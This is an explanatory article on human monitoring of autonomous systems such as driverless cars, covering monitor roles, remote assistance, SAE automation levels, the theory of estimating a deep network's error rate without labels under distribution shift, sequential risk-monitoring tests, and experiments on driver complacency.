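# Human monitoring of autonomous systems, and validating deep networks that run without it

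## What a human monitor does for an autonomous system

A human monitor watches an automated system in operation and can intervene before it does harm, as a test driver does in an experimental self-driving car. Many autonomous systems use deep neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples, to interpret the signals from their cameras and other sensors. A survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, gives self-driving cars, surgical robots and drones flying over cities as examples. Developers tested many such systems with a person watching, and some, above all driverless taxis, now run without one. Removing the person removes both a safeguard and the most direct source of information about whether the network was right. Much of the difficulty of checking these systems in use comes from losing that information.

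### How a deep network works, and why it is hard to check

A deep network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness values in a camera image. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes a new list to the next layer. The last layer produces the output, such as "pedestrian" or "car". To set the weights, developers start from arbitrary values, run the network on examples with known answers, measure the error, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. They repeat this until the network makes few errors on these examples.

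Engineers call the result a black box. They can read every weight, but the weights are not written as rules such as "stop for a red light", and it is hard to trace why a given image led to a given output.

The network's own confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. A network that sorts images into categories usually scores each category with a formula called softmax, which takes the raw numbers z₁, z₂, … from the last layer and turns each zᵢ into exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all categories. The scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they look like probabilities. Ferreira and colleagues point out that softmax only rescales the numbers and often yields scores that are too high. Suppose a network has three categories, pedestrian, cyclist and car, and a dog runs into the road. If the raw numbers are 5, 2 and 1, the score for "pedestrian" is 0.94. The network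 could not have answered correctly because it has no category for dogs, and the score doesn't show this.

Engineers verify a product by checking whether it meets its specification, the written statement of what it must do, and validate it by checking whether it is fit for its real use. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the software engineer Barry Boehm with summarizing the difference in 1984 as two questions, "am I building the right product?" for validation and "am I building the product right?" for verification.

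Verification works well where engineers can write an exact condition. To keep a mobile factory robot from hitting people, they can require that its braking distance stay shorter than the distance to any obstacle its laser detects, and then check that it does. Developers use a network to recognize pedestrians in camera images because they cannot write an exact condition for which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian. They therefore have no full specification to verify the network against.

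That makes validation more important. The usual method is to hold back some data during training and then measure the network's accuracy on it. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues argue in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* that this figure generally does not represent accuracy in use, because the held-back data resemble the training data more closely than real-world data do. They cite networks for detecting polyps that found far fewer of them after a change of hospital or lighting. A distribution shift is a change between the data used to build and test a network and the data it receives in use. For example, a pedestrian detector trained on summer images may later have to detect people in winter coats. A single input unlike the training data, such as the dog above, is an out-of-distribution input. Such inputs are not the same as errors, since a network may handle an unusual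 image correctly and fail on an ordinary one.

More testing can find more of a network's failures before deployment, but not all of them. A tester would need an accurate model of everything the network may encounter to draw test inputs that cover it all, and Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues judge that building such a model is as hard as training a network that generalises perfectly. Some failures will therefore first appear in operation, where a human monitor, if there is one, may catch them.

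### The four jobs of a monitor

A human monitor can do four separate jobs in a single incident. For example, a test driver sees the car drift towards a parked lorry, decides that it will not turn away in time, takes the wheel, and later tells the engineers that the network had classed the lorry as open road.

One job of a human monitor is to notice errors. The driver compares the car's behaviour with what they see on the road, which is useful because the driver's eyesight does not depend on the network. People do this imperfectly, and they can gradually lose their independence from the system. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), a paper on kinds of human involvement, describes a clinician who has worked with an automatic warning system in intensive care for so long that they have adopted its way of representing risk.

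The driver must also judge how serious the error is, since many errors do no harm. Ferreira and colleagues report work by Dreossi and others on an obstacle detector in an autonomous vehicle, whose mistakes were dangerous only at certain combinations of speed and distance to other vehicles. A driver who sees the whole scene takes speed and distance into account without thinking. A label such as "car" or "no car" does not include that information.

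The monitor must then be able to intervene, which takes controls, authority and time. Baum and Laux use emergency braking to show the limits of intervention. The car brakes too fast for anyone to correct it, so having a person in the car is no safeguard against a mistaken emergency stop.

The monitor's last job, supplying the correct answer, is easy to overlook because it doesn't prevent failures as they happen. Engineers judge a network's output against ground truth, the correct answer for a given input. A label is a record of ground truth, usually supplied by a person after the event. Even a takeover with no explanation is a crude label, because it marks a moment when a competent person thought the system was going wrong. Developers can use such records directly. Kuhn and colleagues, whose work Ferreira and colleagues summarise, trained a program to predict disengagements, the moments when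 automated driving ends and a person takes over, from the camera images and vehicle data that preceded past ones.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation the human was there to prevent harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons to authorise an action, and in machine learning to provide feedback and labels for training. The test driver of a self-driving car does both the aviation job and the machine-learning job, so without the driver the car loses its safeguard and the developer loses labels from the moments when the network was performing poorly.

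The inputs that a network meets in operation arrive without labels, so any automatic check on its correctness must use what Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues call a surrogate, a measurable quantity that tends to change when the outputs become less reliable. People can label recordings later, but only a small part of them. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, reported in February 2026 that its cars drove over four million miles a week. At an assumed average of 25 miles an hour, that is about 160,000 hours of driving. The roughly 70 remote staff on duty at any time work fewer than 12,000 hours a week in total, so they could not watch a tenth of it even if they did nothing else. Some ground truth needs no labeller, since a collision usually shows that something went wrong, but it comes late and leaves out every error that did no damage.

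### Approving, watching, answering and reviewing

Baum and Laux distinguish the roles people play in an automated system by what happens if the person does nothing. If the person must approve each action, nothing happens. They call this person a "gate", and their example is a car that changes lanes only after the driver confirms. If the person watches and may step in, the action goes ahead. This person is a "switch", like a driver who can override the route the car has chosen. Having a gate guarantees little by itself, because someone who clicks "approve" every time without looking is still a gate but catches no errors.

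A person who reviews records later, from daily logs or a weekly audit, can notice errors, judge them and supply labels, often more carefully than someone at the wheel could. The reviewer can change how the system behaves in future but cannot undo a decision that has already taken effect. Baum and Laux also include people who set limits in advance, such as the distance at which emergency braking should begin.

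Remote assistance is harder to classify. The term means information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle, usually at the vehicle's request. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that its remote staff do not continuously monitor any vehicle. They respond to specific requests from the driving system, which may use or reject their advice. About one person is on duty for every 43 cars in the 3,000-vehicle fleet. The people on duty include an event response team for crashes and other incidents. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), members of this team are the only staff who can move a stopped vehicle. Tesla, by contrast, told the office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

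While a car waits for an answer, the remote assistant resembles a gate for that one decision, but the assistant has no part in anything else the car does. The driving system, rather than a person, has to notice a difficulty before a request goes out. If the network misreads a scene and gives its mistake a high score, the software may send no request, and no human learns of the error at the time. Human answers are not always correct labels either. In one case under federal investigation, a car passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant wrongly answered "No" to its question. A count of requests would at least show how often the driving software requests help, but all seven companies declined to provide one when Markey's office asked.

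### Driving automation from Level 2 to Level 4

The standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and the middle levels show how the monitor's jobs shift from the human to the system. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the human is still the driver, both legally and in practice. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the US road-safety regulator, describes the person's role as "You drive, you monitor." The driver has all four jobs at all times. At Level 3 the system drives and is mainly responsible for noticing that something is wrong, while the human must be available to take over on request.

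SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* defines a role as what a person is supposed to do under the system's design, which may not match what the person does. The levels describe these intended roles. A Level 2 car is still Level 2 when its driver is inattentive, so the level alone is not evidence that anyone is monitoring.

A system at any level from 1 to 4 is meant to work only under stated conditions, such as certain places, speeds and weather, which are called its operational design domain. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a Level 3 feature for slow, dense traffic on divided highways. When the traffic clears, the car has left the domain, and the system alerts the driver in time to resume driving.

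At Level 4 no such driver exists. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) cites the SAE definition of this level. Under that definition, the vehicle handles all driving, monitoring and safety-critical functions "without human intervention", but only in restricted areas or conditions, and it must manage failures and stop safely by itself. Waymo describes its system as Level 4.

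A safe stop is one kind of fallback state, a condition that the system can enter without help and in which risk is acceptably low. The industry's term is "minimal risk condition", and FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in a European glossary, describes it as stable and stopped. A car that loses its connection to remote assistance and pulls onto the hard shoulder has reached this condition. There is less agreement on how low the risk must be. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes the attainable state, which a vehicle can reach given the limits of its driving software, from the expected state, which it should reach if only the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings set the limits. For example, a car with working brakes and steering may be next to an empty shoulder but have software that can only stop it in the traffic lane. Stopping in the lane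 is then the attainable state, and stopping on the shoulder, as a human driver would have done, is the expected one.

### Two questions about errors

A person at the wheel helps to answer two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether the network's current output is wrong, meaning that its output f(x) for a particular input x differs from the correct answer y. The answer is useful only if it comes before the vehicle acts. The second is whether the failure rate is still acceptable, meaning that the share of all inputs, under present conditions, for which f(x) differs from y is below a set limit. An answer to this question may be soon enough next week, and labels for a random sample are enough to estimate the rate.

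Finding out how often a network fails can leave open whether a particular output is wrong, and vice versa. Suppose a network misreads one traffic light in 1,000, and after a distribution shift it misreads three. Any single reading is still 99.7 per cent likely to be correct, so a person who checks one reading learns almost nothing about the change. A person who labels 10,000 randomly chosen readings should find about 30 errors, up from about 10 before the shift. But even with an exact failure rate, a car at a junction cannot determine whether it has misread the light in front of it. Test drivers provided evidence on both questions, since each takeover dealt with one error and the number of takeovers per mile gave a rough failure rate. Without test drivers, developers need separate ways to catch individual errors and to estimate the failure rate.

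The obvious substitute for a human monitor that checks single outputs is a runtime monitor, a program that runs beside the network and raises an alarm when an output may be wrong. It can miss an error, as when the network takes a pedestrian at dusk for part of a hedge and no alarm sounds. It can also raise a false alarm over a correct output, as when the network correctly reports a clear road but the monitor reacts to glare on the lens and the car brakes unnecessarily. Designers can nearly always reduce one kind of failure by accepting more of the other. A car that stopped for every object its laser detected would rarely miss a pedestrian, but Ferreira and colleagues reject that rule as too conservative because the car could not drive much.

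Developers can count alarms from the car's records. But to count misses, which are errors that raised no alarm, they need the correct answers that a human monitor used to supply.

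## Theory: what can be inferred about errors without correct answers

When a network runs without a human monitor, its developer still has every input, output and intermediate value, but hardly any correct answers. The developer can work out how often the network is wrong from these records if, but only if, they know how the new conditions differ from the test conditions. Without that knowledge, collecting more records doesn't help.

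### Two worlds with the same images

Suppose a delivery drone uses a network to judge from a camera image whether the ground below is safe to land on. The network has judged 10,000 images, including 1,000 of smooth white surfaces, and it output "safe" for all 1,000 of these. The white surfaces could all be snow-covered fields, in which case "safe" is correct, or they could all be ponds with snow on thin ice, in which case it is wrong. Everything else is the same in both cases, including 200 mistakes on the other 9,000 images.

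The images are identical, but the correct answers differ in 10 per cent of cases. Across 10,000 cases each, the network is 98 per cent accurate over the fields and 88 per cent accurate over the ponds.

A runtime monitor without labels can use only the images, the outputs and the network's internal numbers. These are the same in both worlds, so the monitor's result is too. If it reports 98 per cent, it is ten points too high over the ponds, while a compromise of 93 per cent is five points off in both worlds. A detector of unusual inputs might raise an alarm over the white surfaces, but it would raise the same alarm over the harmless fields.

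Adding a radar that distinguishes ice from soil would give the network different inputs for the field and the pond, but the problem remains for any two situations that the camera and radar together cannot tell apart. People who label recordings and see only the white image cannot tell a field from a pond either, so a reliable label requires information that the network did not have, such as a map or a later photograph.

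### The general result

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that this problem is general. Let p₀(x, y) describe how often each input x occurs with each correct answer y in the developer's labelled test data. In the new conditions the developer sees only inputs, and p₁(x) describes how often each one occurs. The proof holds even if the developer knows both p₀(x, y) and p₁(x) exactly, as if from unlimited data. The developer still doesn't know p₁(y | x), the probability of each correct answer for a given input in the new conditions.

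Their proposition concerns an arbitrary classifier, meaning any rule that assigns inputs to categories. The developer can determine its accuracy on the new data if and only if the known quantities, together with any assumptions about the shift, allow only one possible p₁(y | x).

If only one p₁(y | x) is possible, the developer can calculate the chance of an error on each input and average it over the new inputs. To prove the converse, suppose that two worlds, A and B, both fit everything the developer knows but differ in the correct answers to some inputs. Suppose also that there are two categories, 0 and 1, and that a classifier outputs 0 wherever the answer 1 is more probable in A than in B, and outputs 1 wherever it is less probable. On every input where the worlds differ, this classifier is more likely to be wrong in A than in B, so its error rate is higher in A. But the developer has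 the same information in both worlds, so no calculation from that information can give the correct error rate in both.

It follows that no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. Any method that succeeds on some shifts relies on an assumption about them, even if that assumption is unstated. Garg and colleagues add that finding the accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best possible predictor. Both require p₁(y | x), and a developer who knew it could find the most probable answer to every input without the network.

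The proof uses a classifier built specifically for the two worlds. Another network may be equally accurate in both, because as many of its answers become right as become wrong. The theorem therefore does not show that every shift hides the accuracy of every network. But the drone example does not need a specially built classifier, because any network that is right about the fields will be wrong about ponds that look the same.

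Making a network's outputs more cautious does not fully solve the problem. Instead of one category, a network can output a prediction set, a list such as "pedestrian or cyclist" that should contain the correct answer at least, say, 90 per cent of the time. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, studied sets that must reach this target separately for every category. They constructed two worlds with the same labelled test data and the same new inputs, but different hidden answers. A rule without new labels can reach the target in both worlds only by making its sets needlessly large in one of them. A set listing every category would always meet the target, but a car could not act on it.

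### What an assumption about the shift buys

Developers can avoid the impossibility result by making an assumption about how conditions have changed. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but p(y | x) stays the same, so a given image is as likely to show a pedestrian as before. The test data must also include every kind of input that now occurs. Under label shift, the mix of correct answers changes but p(x | y) stays the same. For example, there may be more pedestrians, but they look the same as before.

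Either assumption lets the developer estimate the new error rate by reweighting the old labelled data. Suppose a simple detector outputs "pedestrian" whenever an image contains an upright shape, and images differ in no other way. In 1,000 test images, 80 of the 100 pedestrians appear as upright shapes, and so do 90 posts and signs. The detector misses 20 pedestrians and mistakes the 90 posts and signs for people, for a total of 110 errors. Later, upright shapes appear in 310 of every 1,000 images instead of 170.

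Under covariate shift, the developer gives each labelled test image the weight p₁(x)/p₀(x). This weight is 310/170, or about 1.82, for images with an upright shape and 690/830, or about 0.83, for the others. With these weights, the 110 old errors count as about 181.

Under label shift the weight is p₁(y)/p₀(y), so the developer must first estimate the new share of pedestrians. The detector outputs "pedestrian" for 80 per cent of pedestrians and 10 per cent of other images. If the share of pedestrians is q, the share of "pedestrian" outputs is 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q). Setting this equal to the observed 0.31 gives q = 0.3. Each pedestrian image now counts three times and each other image 7/9 times, which gives a weighted total of 130 errors.

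Both assumptions can also be false. If the city has only put up more posts, there are still 100 pedestrians, and the detector makes 250 errors.

| Situation, per 1,000 images | Upright shapes | Shapes that are pedestrians | Pedestrians without an upright shape | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test data | 170 | 80 | 20 | 110 |
| Covariate shift | 310 | 146 | 17 | 181 |
| Label shift | 310 | 240 | 60 | 130 |
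| More posts, same pedestrians | 310 | 80 | 20 | 250 |

The developer observes only that 310 images contain upright shapes, which fits all three new situations, so the developer cannot tell from the unlabelled data which assumption is correct. Garg and colleagues make the same point with inputs drawn from two overlapping bell curves, where the covariate-shift and label-shift estimates differ for every classifier. To choose between the assumptions, a developer needs either labels or outside knowledge of the cause of the shift. Such knowledge is sometimes reliable. For example, an operator that extends its service into the evening knows that the share of dark images will rise, although it may not know whether people also behave differently after dark.

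Label-free estimates can still work well in practice. Garg and colleagues propose Average Thresholded Confidence, which estimates the error rate from the network's confidence scores. Suppose the network makes errors on 8 per cent of labelled test images. The developer finds the score below which 8 per cent of those images fall. If 15 per cent of new images fall below the same score, the estimated error rate is 15 per cent. On new photographs collected to resemble ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, the estimate was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 6 points for an estimate based on the network's average confidence.

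The method did much worse when familiar categories contained unfamiliar kinds of things, such as dog breeds that were absent from the network's training data. Its average error then ranged from about 7 to 18 points across four datasets, although it still beat the alternatives. These experiments show that the theorem's worst case does not occur in every shift, but a developer without labels cannot tell whether a low estimate comes from a shift on which the method works or one on which it fails.

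### Checking repeatedly with a few labels

A developer who has correct answers for a random sample of new inputs can estimate the error rate without assuming anything about the shift. The remaining statistical problem is how to check continuously and react soon after the network gets worse.

Repeating an ordinary test makes a false alarm more likely. A 5 per cent chance of a false alarm is acceptable for a single test, but if a developer runs the test on a fresh sample every day for 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 per cent. Sequential tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the developer checks.

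Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, explain such a test as a betting game. The quantity to monitor is the risk, the expected loss per decision. If every error counts as 1 and every correct output as 0, the risk is simply the error rate. The developer sets a limit ε on the risk and an acceptable chance δ of a false alarm, and then takes these steps:

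1. Start with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. For each new labelled output, record the loss z and multiply the stake by 1 + λ(z − ε). The number λ is the size of the bet, and the developer must choose it before seeing z.
3. Raise an alarm when the stake reaches 1/δ.

For example, if the limit is 2 per cent and the acceptable chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent, the alarm sounds when the stake reaches 20. With λ at about 1.02, each error doubles the stake and each correct output reduces it by about 2 per cent. If the true error rate is 2 per cent, gains and losses balance on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20 by Ville's inequality, however long the monitoring lasts. If the true rate is 4 per cent, the stake tends to grow and reaches 20 after roughly 400 labels on average.

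That waiting time is the detection delay. The guarantee covers only false alarms and sets no limit on how long the test may take to find a real problem. Timans and colleagues also assume that the correct answer becomes available after every decision, which is unrealistic for a driverless car.

#### Adding machine-made labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of true labels needed by adding artificial ones, in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. A second model labels a large batch of inputs, and the developer uses a small set of true labels to correct the resulting estimate of the error rate. For example, the second model's labels might give an error rate of 3 per cent on the large batch and 4 per cent on the small set, where the true labels give 6 per cent. The developer adds the 2-point difference to the 3 per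 cent and gets 5 per cent. On average this estimate is correct even if the second model is poor, although a better one makes it less variable.

The method tracks the running risk, which is the average of the risks R₁ to R_t at all time steps so far. It calculates a cautious lower bound for this average and a cautious upper bound for the original risk R₀, and raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a set tolerance. In the main experiments, the chance of ever raising a false alarm was at most 25 per cent, which is a loose limit for a system whose alarms would ground a fleet.

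In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to small photographs, giving the monitor one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. The running risk crossed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised its alarm at about step 760, and a method using only true labels did so at about step 800. A method without labels raised no alarm. In a test on a question-answering language model, the risk crossed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised its alarm at about step 500, and the method using only true labels did so at about step 530. Adding artificial labels to the true ones thus shortened the delay between crossing and alarm by 12 to 20 per cent.

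Averaging over the whole past adds a further delay. Suppose a network's error rate is 1 per cent for 1,000 days and then rises to 5 per cent, and the alarm limit is 2 per cent. The running average does not reach the limit until 333 days after the change, even if the developer knows every error. Zhang and colleagues aim their method at lasting deterioration rather than sudden failures. The betting test has a similar weakness, because a long run of correct outputs shrinks the stake almost to nothing. Designers can prevent this by resetting the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but the guarantee then limits false alarms only over a stated period, rather than for ever.

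#### Testing the covariate-shift assumption

Labels can also be used to test whether a shift is the harmless kind that reweighting can handle. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) scores each new labelled example by how far the prediction was from the correct answer, then ranks that score among the scores of earlier examples. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and betting on the ranks earns nothing on average. Large winnings are therefore evidence of a change. If the alarm is raised only when the bettor's money reaches 100 times the starting stake, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 per cent.

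When the mix of inputs starts to change, WATCH estimates how much more common each kind of input has become and reweights the earlier examples, as in the covariate-shift calculation above. If the reweighted ranks still look wrong, either the estimated weights are inaccurate or the relation between inputs and answers has changed. A second monitor that tracks only the inputs helps to separate these causes. If the main test raises an alarm but the inputs have not changed, this suggests that the correct answers have.

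Prinster and colleagues changed the relation between inputs and answers in data on medical spending, bicycle hire and superconducting materials. WATCH took an average of 116 to 190 labelled observations to raise an alarm, while an earlier method that tracks the loss directly took 537 to 803 with the same 1 per cent limit on false alarms. The advantage was much smaller when both methods could raise a false alarm about once in 20,000 observations, and on the bicycle data WATCH took 156 observations and the earlier method 154. The methods also test different things, since a change in the pattern of errors does not always mean the error rate is too high.

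The theory allows new data to depend on which values occurred earlier, but not on their order. Early versions of the paper omitted this condition. Prinster and colleagues later added it and state that it holds for the covariate-shift test in their experiments.

### Deciding when to ask for a label

All these experiments supplied labels at a steady rate. An operator with a small budget must also decide which outputs to label. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) analyses this choice. If a developer labels one output in 100 at regular intervals, a change that comes just after one label goes unnoticed for at least 99 more outputs. Cao proves that timing labels differently cannot remove this wait if the timing depends only on past labels. At a label rate b, the wait adds about 1/b outputs to the worst-case delay, on top of the time needed to gather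 evidence. The work is a single-author preprint, and Cao discloses using language models to develop the proofs, so the theorem deserves more caution than an established result.

A developer can observe inputs without labelling them, and a change in the inputs can prompt the developer to start labelling at once. Cao tested this with a model trained on Californian census data to predict income. The budget allowed labels for 0.2 per cent of cases in normal conditions. When data from other states raised the error rate, a rule that used the inputs to trigger labelling raised an alarm after an average of 1,245 to 2,230 cases, depending on the state. The best of three rules based only on past labels took more than 12 times as long.

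When Cao changed the correct answers but not the inputs, the input-based rule raised no alarm within 200,000 cases in 458 of 500 runs. The rule based on past labels always raised an alarm, after about 19,000 cases on average. A combination of the two rules took about 42,000 cases and failed to raise an alarm in 4 runs. These results fit the impossibility theorem, because unchanged inputs carry no information about a change in the answers.

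A rule that requests labels when inputs change can also waste them. Data from Washington, DC, and from South Dakota differed from the Californian data by similar amounts, but the model's error rate fell from 17.1 to 14.9 per cent in Washington and rose to 27.8 per cent in South Dakota. The shift to Washington was harmless, yet the input-based rule requested labels for more than 99.7 per cent of cases there, which a company that had hired reviewers for 0.2 per cent of cases could not have supplied.

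### The price of labels

The number of labels depends strongly on how rare the errors are. Suppose a developer wants to know whether the error rate is still r₀ or has risen to r₁, and labels a single random sample to find out. The test should have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the rate is still r₀, and a 90 per cent chance of an alarm if it is r₁. The usual approximation for the sample size is

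n = [(1.645 √(r₀(1 − r₀)) + 1.282 √(r₁(1 − r₁))) / (r₁ − r₀)]²

where 1.645 and 1.282 are the points that cut off the top 5 and 10 per cent of a standard bell curve.

Telling an error rate of 2 per cent from one of 4 per cent takes about 580 labels. The reviewer should find about 12 errors at the lower rate and 23 at the higher one, and raises an alarm at 18 or more. Telling 1 error in 100,000 from 2 in 100,000 takes about 1.2 million labels, and the reviewer should find about 12 errors at the lower rate and 24 at the higher one. Both tests depend on finding about a dozen extra errors, and when errors are rare the reviewer must check far more outputs to find them. As a rule of thumb, detecting a doubling takes about 12/r₀ labels, where r₀ is the original error rate. Much the same arithmetic applies to attempts to demonstrate safety by counting miles without a failure.

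At ten seconds per label, 580 labels take less than two hours, while 1.2 million take about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. A sequential test may finish earlier when the change is large, and machine-made labels can save some effort, but a 20 per cent saving on 1.2 million labels would still leave almost a million.

Rare categories mean that even more labels are needed, because a network can have an acceptable overall error rate and still usually fail on one category. Han and colleagues calculated how many labels from the new conditions their prediction sets need. With 60 kinds of human action, a 90 per cent target for each and 95 per cent confidence overall, the method needs 74 labels per action before it can rule anything out for every action, or 4,440 labels in total if the reviewer can collect equal numbers of each. A random sample contains fewer examples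 of the rare categories. In a simulation with 345 categories, the most common ten times as frequent as the rarest, about 31,000 random labels still left 59 per cent of the categories without enough examples.

### The person as a reviewer of samples

The person who used to watch the system can therefore label samples of its recordings instead. The samples must be random, or at least drawn with known probabilities that the developer can correct for. They must also include outputs that raised no alarm, because any misses are among those.

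This works for common errors. A few hundred labels a week would show whether the share of images a pedestrian detector misreads has doubled from 2 to 4 per cent, and the result would hold under any kind of shift. But the review cannot catch individual errors in time.

Having people review a sample of outputs does not work for errors as rare as 1 in 100,000, even with unlimited staff, unless their labels are extremely accurate. Suppose a reviewer wrongly marks one correct output in 1,000 as an error. This adds less than one false error to the 12 or 23 real ones in a sample of 580, but about 1,200 to the 12 or 24 real ones in a sample of 1.2 million. Other people could recheck each apparent error, but the count would still miss any real errors that the reviewer had marked correct.

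## Experiments on people who monitor automation

A person watching a system live may be able to stop an error before it happens, while a reviewer who labels recordings finds it only afterward. Psychologists and engineers have measured how often live monitors succeed. Their results matter even for systems that run without a human monitor, because they indicate what an automatic replacement has to match. In the experiments, most people stepped in when they should have, but a sizeable minority did not, including some who were looking straight at the danger.

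### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), an article about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, argues that this leaves the operator to watch for faults and take over when one occurs, and that automation makes people worse at both.

Monitoring automation is hard because almost nothing happens on the display. Bainbridge cited experiments that Mackworth published in 1950 as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on such a display for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone must notice when the alarm fails, and people pay little attention to equipment that has worked well for a long time.

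Taking over from automation is hard because skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one, and has to take over when something has already gone wrong. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't prepare this way.

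She also pointed out that when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept. This applies to some deep networks more than others. A driver can recognise a lorry without the network's help, but a doctor has no way to check a network that finds disease in scans that look normal to doctors.

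People get worse at monitoring as automation improves, so a better system does not always mean fewer accidents. Suppose a car makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its driver misses one error in 20. One error then goes uncorrected every 20,000 miles. If engineers cut the error rate to one in 10,000 miles, but the driver gets so used to good performance that they miss half the errors, one error still goes uncorrected every 20,000 miles.

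### Backing up an automatic monitor

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people detect an automatic monitor's failures. Forty people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

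For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the alternating one. The researchers called this complacency. Since some of these people had a routine that was constantly poor, complacency may depend on the routine's predictability as well as its good performance.

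When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently regardless of the routine's reliability, so the difficulty in this experiment came from dividing attention between tasks. This does not clearly contradict Bainbridge's claim that people cannot watch for rare faults. The sessions lasted only half an hour, about the limit she gave, and the malfunctions were not truly rare, since they had to occur fairly often for the routine's reliability to change every ten minutes.

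According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not seem to overcome it.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) studied drivers whose only task was to supervise. Its three experiments involved 106 Volvo employees, excluding test drivers and anyone who worked on driving automation. Each participant sat at the wheel of an automated car that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly as it followed another car around a test track. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved to avoid an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. The participant could have glimpsed the obstacle from a bend several seconds earlier, and now had about three seconds before reaching it.

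In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 drivers to supervise the car and not to use their phones, but gave them no reminders. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the car reached the obstacle. The car braked by itself in this experiment. Six drivers steered away, only one of them before the braking began.

In the other two experiments the car neither braked nor gave a warning, and the 76 drivers had to act to avoid a collision. Sixteen of them received a short manual on the car's limits, and the other 60 received half an hour of training, which covered objects on the road that the car would not detect. A researcher in the back seat watched the driver's face on video and triggered a reminder according to fixed rules, for example when a single glance away lasted more than 3.4 seconds. Half of the trained drivers also received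 reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

The reminders improved attention. In the group with the manual, the median share of glances away that lasted more than two seconds was 7.0 per cent, compared with 11.3 per cent in the first experiment, and nobody looked away for more than eight seconds. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers, or 28 per cent, hit the obstacle. The reminder to keep hands on the wheel did not reduce crashes. Nine of the 30 drivers who received it crashed, compared with seven of the 30 trained drivers who did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

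Among the drivers given the manual, all five who crashed had their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds. Among the trained drivers, 38 per cent of those who crashed glanced away at least once in that interval, compared with 7 per cent of those who avoided the obstacle. Inattention therefore played a part but does not explain all the crashes.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed the actions of the same 76 drivers and report that 95 per cent of those who crashed had expected the car to deal with the obstacle, although the researchers had told them otherwise. On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, and the others at 3.8. The drivers gave these ratings after the event, so some may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight. Those who crashed had often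 done the first of a monitor's four jobs, noticing, but failed to judge that the car would not act.

Seeing the car fail once did not stop some drivers from hitting an obstacle later. Halfway through the drive, each of the 16 drivers who had read the manual had the car drift into the next lane, and six of them did not correct it. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the rubbish bag.

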